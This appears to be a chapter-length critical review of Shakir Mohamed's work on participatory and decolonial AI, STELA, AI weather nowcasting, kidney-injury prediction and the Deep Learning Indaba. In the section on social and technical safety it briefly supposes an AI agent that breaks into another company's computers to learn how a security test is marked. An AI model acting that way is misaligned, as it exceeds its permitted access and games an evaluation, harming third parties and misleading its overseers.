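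Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, later compared guidance on participation with practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommended participation as a way to share decision-making power. They then surveyed 130 people who said they worked on AI systems, and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who were not users, but only 11% had involved them. Most contact with outsiders consisted of testing a prototype or its usability, after the team had made the main decisions. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's aims together with the people it would affect. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only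 about bad press.

These percentages are rough. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, a paid survey service that could not select AI practitioners directly, so they relied on people's own accounts of their jobs. But the gap is wide, and the volunteer interviewees seemed more sympathetic to participation than most. In the terms of "Power to the People?", companies mostly practise process improvement, with paying customers as the participants.

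### STELA: asking people what a chatbot should say

DeepMind researchers, again including Mohamed, tried to involve people whom developers seldom consult. In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues asked 44 people in the United States how a chatbot should behave. They recruited 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 people of South-East Asian background, and paid each $150.

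Experts on hate speech first listed harmful themes for each group. The researchers then had one language model provoke another into conversations on these themes. For each session, they chose six to ten conversations that were neither plainly harmless nor very offensive. Participants rated the conversations alone, discussed them in 90-minute video sessions of four to six people, and rated them again. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural South-East Asia that five years in industry meant they no longer counted as underprivileged and so could not have a scholarship. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted it could not tell and referred the user to someone who could.

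Two of the researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what people had said. The team then compared these rules with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set that fell into some of the main categories, and a rule could count in more than one.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
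|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble about what it knows | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |

Participants wanted a chatbot to be even-handed, give its sources and avoid guessing who the user was. The developers' rules dealt more with abuse and danger, and only Claude's mentioned risks to human existence. The participants' silence on such risks doesn't show that they thought them unimportant, because the researchers had chosen conversations about stereotypes for them to discuss, which gave them no reason to raise the subject. The researchers had also left out the most offensive conversations, so participants had less abuse to object to.

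Groups this small can reveal a concern that developers overlooked and people's reasons for it, but not how common it is. A view held by one person in ten would be missing from a random group of nine about 39% of the time, and these participants were not a random sample. Comparisons between the communities are even less reliable. The Latino sessions produced five rules on impartiality and the African American sessions four, but this difference does not show that one community cares more about it.

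Bergman and colleagues acknowledged that the study was not fully participatory, because participants neither proposed the rules nor used the chatbot directly. They also left open whether a model that followed these rules would do less harm than one that followed a developer's rules. The study counts as process improvement on the scale in "Power to the People?", although it involved people whom companies usually leave out.

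### Replacing people with language models

Some researchers have proposed that language models should stand in for human participants. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024), which Mohamed co-wrote with seven others, reviewed 16 such proposals (13 papers and three commercial products). Proponents promised greater speed or scale in 14 of them and lower costs in eight. In eight, they said that models could add the views of more kinds of people, and in six, that simulation would spare real people from harm. Ten of the 16 were clearly in favour of substitution, and only one was mainly critical.

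Agnew and colleagues found practical faults in the models of 2023, which made up facts, continued to reflect the attitudes of the period in which they were trained, and imitated older, religious or widowed people poorly. The researchers accepted that better models might overcome these faults, and models have improved greatly since. But the researchers' main objections do not depend on how good the models are.

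The first concerns power. A real participant can withdraw, complain or tell a regulator what a company is doing. A simulated participant does none of this on that person's behalf, so control shifts from the participant to the developer. This is especially awkward when the people simulated belong to groups that researchers have long excluded, because a simulation meant to remedy their exclusion leaves them out again.

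The other objection is about how well researchers can understand a participant. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that wanders into a laboratory and happens to press the button for "I prefer the first design". The researcher should not count this as a vote, because nothing shows that the alien has preferences or meant to express one. Pressing the button has meaning when a human participant does it because the researcher can imagine being in that person's place. A language model is less strange than the alien because it learns from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues thought that researchers could "trade places" with it only to a very limited extent.

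The argument about power is convincing where participants have some power. A crowd worker who labels sentences for a few cents can no more change the project than a model can, and by Mohamed's definition is not taking part in its design. Replacing the worker with a model would take away their income and perhaps make the labels less accurate, but it would take away little influence. The argument about understanding is weaker when the aim is only prediction. If simulated answers kept matching those of real voters, a pollster could use them without knowing what the model experiences, if anything. But the pollster would still have to survey real people to check the match, and this would be hardest for small groups because there is least data about them.

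*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) likewise supports using models to complement human participants but not to replace them. STELA had already done this by having a model write the conversations and people judge them.

### Social and technical safety

STELA was a study of value alignment, which is usually treated as part of AI safety. Mohamed had already addressed AI safety in "Decolonial AI", where he and his colleagues criticised the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference of AI researchers and others in California. They agreed that the principles' main concerns, autonomous weapons and the safety of very general AI, were critical, but objected that the principles did not address whose values AI would represent, or recognise that people in conflict zones in poorer countries face the dangers first. This is a little harsh,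 since the principles do call for respect for cultural diversity and for sharing the benefits of AI widely, though they do not specify who decides what that requires.

Researchers in technical safety study the specification problem, a mismatch between what people want a system to do and what it does. Mohamed and colleagues pointed out that this definition leaves open which people are meant. They wanted the field to discuss social safety "alongside" technical safety, and they also called for new technical research on value alignment, privacy and interpretability (the study of how models arrive at their outputs).

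Developers have sometimes decided rather casually whose values to use. According to *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, researchers at Anthropic said in 2021 that they chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria because the words were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. OpenAI and DeepMind then adopted versions of the same list. *Desired behaviors* calls Anthropic's reasoning circular because it justifies the values by what the developers already wanted.

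"Decolonial AI" does not define social safety closely. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) give a better idea of what it might cover in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a review of computing research. Mohamed is not one of the authors, though they share his approach. They distinguish five types of harm:

- **Representational harms** demean or stereotype a group, as when a detector treats the word "gay" as toxic.
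- **Allocative harms** deny people jobs, loans or other opportunities.
- **Quality-of-service harms** occur when a system works worse for some people, like the filter in the invented example.
- **Interpersonal harms** affect people's safety and their relations with others, and include harassment and loss of privacy.
- **Societal harms** damage institutions, culture or the environment.

A system could do all five while following its instructions exactly, so a developer who checks only for obedience will miss them.

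The opposite failure is just as possible, because an advanced system can be dangerous no matter whose values its developers chose. Suppose a developer tells an agent to score well on a security test, and the agent breaks into another company's computers to learn how the test is marked. Hardly anyone would approve of the break-in, so consulting more widely about values would probably not prevent it.

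A broader research agenda can also divert a laboratory's limited money and its managers' limited attention from urgent work such as keeping agents contained. Mohamed could reply that the two kinds of work need different people, since a sociologist who runs focus groups would not otherwise be securing a test environment. That is true, but both are paid for from the same budget, and "Decolonial AI" offers no rule for setting priorities when they compete.

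In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) give some idea of how far one research community has already broadened its interests. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, and found 497 papers on alignment from 2022 to 2025. They kept the 281 that dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus. Of these, 75 were about learning from people's preferences and optimising for them, 45 about bias and fairness, 32 about safety constraints such as resisting attempts to provoke harmful answers, and 66 about values, morality or culture. The rest covered personalisation, work across languages and factual reliability.

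Dönmez and Falenska included only sociotechnical papers from one archive, so these figures do not show how alignment research as a whole divides between social and technical work. They do show that papers with a social focus do not always answer Mohamed's question. The papers often did not make clear whose judgements a model should follow, and the most common label for what researchers wanted to align was "underspecified". The annotators assigned these labels from titles and abstracts, so the full texts of some papers may be clearer.

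Dönmez and Falenska suggest a layered arrangement that could serve both kinds of safety. Some constraints, such as those against serious harm, deception and coercion, would apply everywhere, and local norms and personal preferences would operate within them. A ban on breaking into other people's computers would be one of the universal constraints. The Latino participants' request that a chatbot avoid the term "illegal aliens" could belong with the local norms and preferences. Somebody would still have to decide which constraints are universal. Bergman and colleagues met this difficulty on a small scale when experts reviewed the participants' rules and found some in tension with human rights or legal standards.

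## Evidence from systems and institutions he helped to build

Mohamed has also helped to build weather models, a medical model and a network of African researchers. These projects show how far he has followed his own advice, and whether doing so changes who benefits from AI.

### Forecasting rain in Britain

Nowcasting is the prediction of weather over the next hour or two, which matters to flood-warning services and air traffic controllers. The standard method, used in PySTEPS, estimates how rain is moving from recent radar images and projects that motion forward with some random variation. It predicts poorly when showers form or die out suddenly. Neural networks trained on radar images did better on light rain, but uncertainty made their forecasts blurry, and the blur increased for times further ahead.

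*Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) presents DGMR, a generative model designed to avoid the blur. Mohamed was the last author, and several of his co-authors worked at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. DGMR takes four radar images covering the previous 20 minutes and predicts the next 18, reaching 90 minutes ahead, at a resolution of one kilometre. Part of its input is random, so it can produce many different forecasts from the same four images.

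Two other networks train DGMR by learning to distinguish its images from real ones. One examines single images and penalises blur, while the other examines sequences and penalises sudden jumps. With only these two, DGMR was about as accurate as assuming the rain would stay where it was, so the researchers added a penalty for any difference between the average of several predicted futures and the rain that fell. They trained the model on British radar data from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. Fewer than 0.4% of the squares in the data had more than 4 mm of rain an hour, so the researchers gave heavy rain extra weight in training.

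A common score for such forecasts is the critical success index, which is the number of squares where a forecast correctly predicted rain above some threshold, divided by the total of those correct predictions, misses and false alarms.

An invented example shows how this can favour blurred forecasts. Suppose 12 mm of rain an hour falls on one square. A sharp forecast puts all of it in the next square. A blurred forecast spreads it evenly over three squares, including the right one, at 4 mm an hour each. With a threshold of 2 mm an hour, the sharp forecast has one miss and one false alarm, so it scores 0. The blurred forecast has one correct prediction and two false alarms, so it scores 1/3. Yet only the sharp forecast warned of a violent shower, although it placed the shower a kilometre away from where it fell.

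In the 2019 tests, DGMR and two other neural networks all beat PySTEPS on this index, and Mohamed said it did little to separate the three. They differed more in level of detail. In forecasts for 90 minutes ahead, one rival network showed no real detail finer than 32 km, and the other showed none finer than 16 km. DGMR's forecasts were about as detailed as real radar images.

The researchers then asked 56 Met Office meteorologists which forecasts were the most accurate and valuable. Each ranked forecasts from DGMR, PySTEPS and one of the rival networks for a different set of 20 rain events. The forecasts were unlabelled and in random order, next to radar images of what had happened. DGMR came first in 89% of the rankings for medium rain and 90% for heavy rain. These are shares of rankings, although Mohamed said in his keynote that almost 90% of the meteorologists preferred DGMR. The closest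 figure for people is the 93% who put DGMR first for a storm over eastern Scotland that all 56 judged.

In interviews, ten of them explained their choices by the location, extent and intensity of the rain, which suggests that they were not judging only by how realistic the pictures looked. Those who sometimes preferred another method said that heavy rain faded too much by 90 minutes in DGMR's forecasts and that DGMR predicted isolated showers poorly.

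This is good evidence that the experts found the forecasts better, but removing the labels could not hide that one rival's pictures looked blocky. The meteorologists also knew the outcome when they judged the forecasts, so the study does not show that the forecasts would help them issue better warnings during a shift.

Mohamed called the study an example of expert participation. The rankings do not count as participation under his own rule, which excludes rating a model's output, but the Met Office's part in the research probably does. The project also focused on predicting heavy rain up to 90 minutes ahead because forecasters needed those predictions. The people who live with the floods had no comparable part in the project.

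### Forecasts for places without radar

Radar covers 99% of the UK and reaches 94% of the population of the mainland United States, but, as Mohamed acknowledged, most countries have nothing like this coverage. Later nowcasting models have not solved this problem. *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* presents a model that combines generative methods with physical rules about how rain moves, but it still needs radar data. *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences*, a review, describes a more promising approach used in a model called MetNet-3. Its developers hid the readings of some weather stations during training and had the model predict them, so that it learned to estimate conditions between stations. This might help countries with few instruments, but nobody can check the estimates where there are no instruments.

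Global weather models depend less on local equipment. Mohamed also worked on GraphCast, which forecasts the whole atmosphere up to ten days ahead in six-hour steps, on a grid of about 25 km. According to his keynote, it beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a forecast in 60 seconds on a single chip. A weather service that cannot afford a supercomputer could run a model of this kind. The European Centre put its own AI model into daily operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one.

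But forecasts that are good on average worldwide can still be poor where they matter most. Rethink Priorities' *Better weather forecasting* estimates that between 260 and 305 million small farms in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have the most to gain. Their owners mainly need rainfall and temperature forecasts, both for the coming days and for the whole season. In 2023 Mohamed listed rainfall as a weakness of most AI models and said that seasonal forecasts had been too poor to have many uses. iAfrica says African forecasts are about 25% less accurate than those in developed countries, though it gives no source or measure for the figure.

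India has gone furthest in getting such forecasts to farmers. In 2025 its agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers predictions of the monsoon's arrival, made partly with a Google model. This gave them access to the forecasts, but whether they gain also depends on how everyone else uses the same information.

### Who gains from a forecast

The Zimbabwean case in Mohamed's keynote probably comes from the El Niño of 1997–98. According to an article from the publisher Tudor Rose, forecasters gave the main rainy months a 50% chance of below-normal rain, a 35% chance of near-normal rain and a 15% chance of above-normal rain. The media warned of catastrophic crop failures. Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their land, some by choice and some because they could not get credit. The rains were close to normal, and people accused the weather service of misleading them,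 although it had given that outcome roughly one chance in three.

A bank that reads the forecast correctly could still refuse credit in this situation. Suppose it makes $30 on a typical farm loan in a normal or wet year and loses $50 in a dry one. If one year in three is dry, it can expect to make about $3 per loan. If a forecast raises the chance of a dry year to one in two, the bank can expect to lose $10 per loan, so it stops lending. The farmer then can't buy seed, although the chance of enough rain is still one in two.

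Researchers later held workshops in Zimbabwe where farmers discussed the forecast with agricultural advisers and compared it with their traditional signs. About 10% of the farmers who had heard the forecast only through another channel used it to change a decision. Tudor Rose reports that attending a workshop made this five times as likely. The same article suggests that farmers may distrust forecasts because the forecasts seem to serve "bankers who restricted credit".

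These results support Mohamed's case for involving the people a system affects, and they include a measured change in behaviour, which is rare in the literature on participation. But a workshop for farmers does not change the bank's calculation. That would take something like insurance that repays the loan after a drought.

The Peruvian case comes from the same El Niño. Mohamed's keynote linked the forecasts to early layoffs, while he told TIME that the industry often misread them. The original research helps to reconcile these accounts. In *Effective & Equitable Dissemination of Seasonal-to-Interannual Climate Forecasts*, Broad, Pfaff and Glantz (2002) studied both the use and non-use of the forecasts. They found that some people had little access to the information or did not understand it, and that others reacted in ways nobody had intended. They also argued that "benefit to society" means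 little without specifying whose benefit counts, because workers, companies, consumers and future generations can have different interests in the same fishery.

Mohamed's third case, north-east Brazil, follows the same pattern as Zimbabwe. Lemos and Dilling (2007), in *Equity in forecasting climate*, reviewed ten years of research on seasonal forecasts and concluded that in many cases the most vulnerable people could not benefit from them. Their review supports Mohamed's concern better than his three examples do, but it does not establish his stronger claim that better models lead to greater harm. In Zimbabwe, the harm came from how banks and the media responded to an uncertain forecast. A more accurate forecast might have spared some farmers by giving near-normal rain a higher probability.

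### Predicting kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, and doctors often notice it only after damage they cannot easily reverse. In *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*, Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues (2019), with Mohamed again as last author, trained a model to predict it up to 48 hours ahead. They used US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) data on 703,782 adult patients at 172 inpatient and 1,062 outpatient sites.

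The model predicted 55.8% of all inpatient episodes, and 90.2% of those severe enough to need dialysis later. It gave two false alerts for every true one. Suppose a ward receives 30 alerts in a month and each episode produces at most one true alert. Then ten alerts are correct, 20 are false, and the model misses about eight other episodes. If a doctor needs ten minutes to check each alert, checking all 30 takes five hours and yields ten early warnings.

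About half of the false alerts in the study still identified patients who had a kidney injury during the same stay, but at a different time than predicted. On the imaginary ward, this leaves about ten alerts a month for patients who had no kidney injury during their stay.

Five hours for ten warnings seems worthwhile only if doctors can do something useful with them. The study used past records, so it could not show whether the warnings would have helped any patient. Other research has found that automatic alerts at the onset of kidney injury do little to change its course. Earlier alerts might do more, but a trial would be needed to establish that.

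Another problem was that about 94% of the veterans were men. The model predicted 44.8% of episodes among women and 56.0% among men. DeepMind did not release the model, so Jie Cao and colleagues built a simpler version from VA records and tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, half of whom were women. They published the results in 2022, and the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* explains them in plain language.

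The rebuilt model predicted kidney injury of any severity about equally well for women and men at Michigan, but its performance differed between them in severe cases. The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher risk to a case that became severe than to one that did not, so guessing would score 50%. They then updated the model with Michigan data and tested it again in both places.

| Severe kidney injury | Women | Men |
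|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt model, VA | 71.1% | 83.9% |
| Rebuilt model, Michigan | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| Updated model, VA | 69.1% | 82.8% |
| Updated model, Michigan | 85.5% | 88.6% |

The update halved the gap at Michigan but did not help women at the VA. Cao told the university that the VA gap had widened. But the change is small, and only 94 women in the whole VA group developed a severe injury during their stay, so the increase may be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the gap persisted.

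This result matters for Mohamed's argument because the obvious technical remedy, adding more women to the data, worked in one health system and failed in the other. The researchers also compared women of similar age, race and medical history in the two systems and still found a difference. They suspected that the VA treats women and men differently. A patient's record shows how ill the patient was and which tests and drugs doctors chose, so a model trained on these records also learns how the hospital treats patients. This is a clearer example of a social cause behind a technical fault than any in Mohamed's keynote, although Cao's team did not identify which practices were responsible.

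The problem with standard scores that the rainfall project exposed also occurs in kidney prediction. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 157,323 hospital admissions in South Korea and the United States. The model with the best conventional score, 0.961 out of 1, did worst in a simulation of its use on a ward. At one common alert threshold, it raised an alarm for more than 98% of the patients who never developed the condition. A model that scored 0.924 raised only about two alerts for each true case it found. A different threshold might suit the first model better, but a hospital that chose by the conventional score alone would not know about the problem.

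In 2020 Mohamed, Tomašev and others published ten guidelines in *Nature Communications* for projects that use AI for social good. They advised researchers to keep their expectations realistic, prefer simple solutions where these work, respect privacy and human rights, and form long-term partnerships with organisations that know the problem. The rainfall and kidney projects both followed the advice on partnership closely, but the kidney project also exposed a weakness in it, because a partner's data describe only the people the partner serves. At the time of the Michigan study, the VA had not put the model into use.

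### The Deep Learning Indaba

Mohamed and others founded the Deep Learning Indaba (an *indaba* is a gathering to discuss a serious matter) because they saw so few Africans at the main AI conferences. The first was held in 2017 at the University of the Witwatersrand, and later ones have been held in other African countries, including Ghana in 2023 and Rwanda in 2025. According to TIME, by 2023 the Indaba was also supporting smaller meetings, called IndabaX, in 36 countries and giving awards for African research.

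TIME also credits the Indaba with bringing together the founders of Masakhane and Lelapa AI, which both work on software for African languages. Masakhane is the volunteer research community that Birhane and colleagues studied, although TIME calls both organisations start-ups. Researchers in Latin America and Eastern Europe followed the Indaba's example and started similar meetings.

Mohamed told the 2023 conference that AI had become more global because of groups like these. They probably did contribute, but over the same years online courses spread and technology companies opened offices in Africa. Some of the people who met at an Indaba would have entered the field anyway. Comparing applicants who won a place with similar applicants who narrowly missed one would give a better idea of what the meeting adds.

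In 2018, Canada refused visas to many African researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in Montreal. Another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), was due to be held in Addis Ababa in 2020, with Mohamed as its senior programme chair. Many Africans would have avoided the visa problem there, but Ethiopia criminalises homosexuality, so queer researchers would have had to choose between their safety and their work. Mohamed, who is both African and queer, wrote about this conflict in 2019.

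The pandemic moved the 2020 conference online before anyone had to make that choice. ICLR eventually met in Kigali in 2023. Rwanda has no law against homosexuality, so meeting there removed the legal danger, though not necessarily the social one. Organisers can sometimes avoid such a conflict by choosing another host, but excluding every country that criminalises homosexuality would rule out much of Africa.

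Attendance and the number of new companies do not show who sets research priorities. Someone who learns machine learning at an Indaba may then join a foreign laboratory. That is good for the researcher and may be good for the field, but the laboratory chooses the problems they work on. A start-up has more freedom, but is limited to what its investors and customers will pay for.

Masakhane is the best evidence of a real shift in research priorities. Its members chose to work on translation for dozens of African languages that large companies had mostly neglected, and they did the research themselves. If they had waited for companies to do it, many of those languages would probably still have no benchmark. But doing the research gave them no control over how companies later use the results.

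Technology companies, including Google, have sponsored the Indaba, and sponsors can influence a programme without dictating it. Organisers who depend on a few large companies may hesitate to invite a speaker who wants to ban those companies' products. The companies also gain early access to the continent's best students. But sponsorship pays for students who could not otherwise attend, and without it the meeting might be limited to people who can pay their own way.

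How much the Indaba's corporate sponsorship matters depends on whether it could survive losing its largest sponsor, and whether it has ever turned down money or hosted a session that a sponsor disliked. Because the Indaba trains researchers, it needs less independence from companies than the African testing institute Mohamed proposed, which would judge those companies' products. But it still needs some if the researchers it trains are to choose their own problems.
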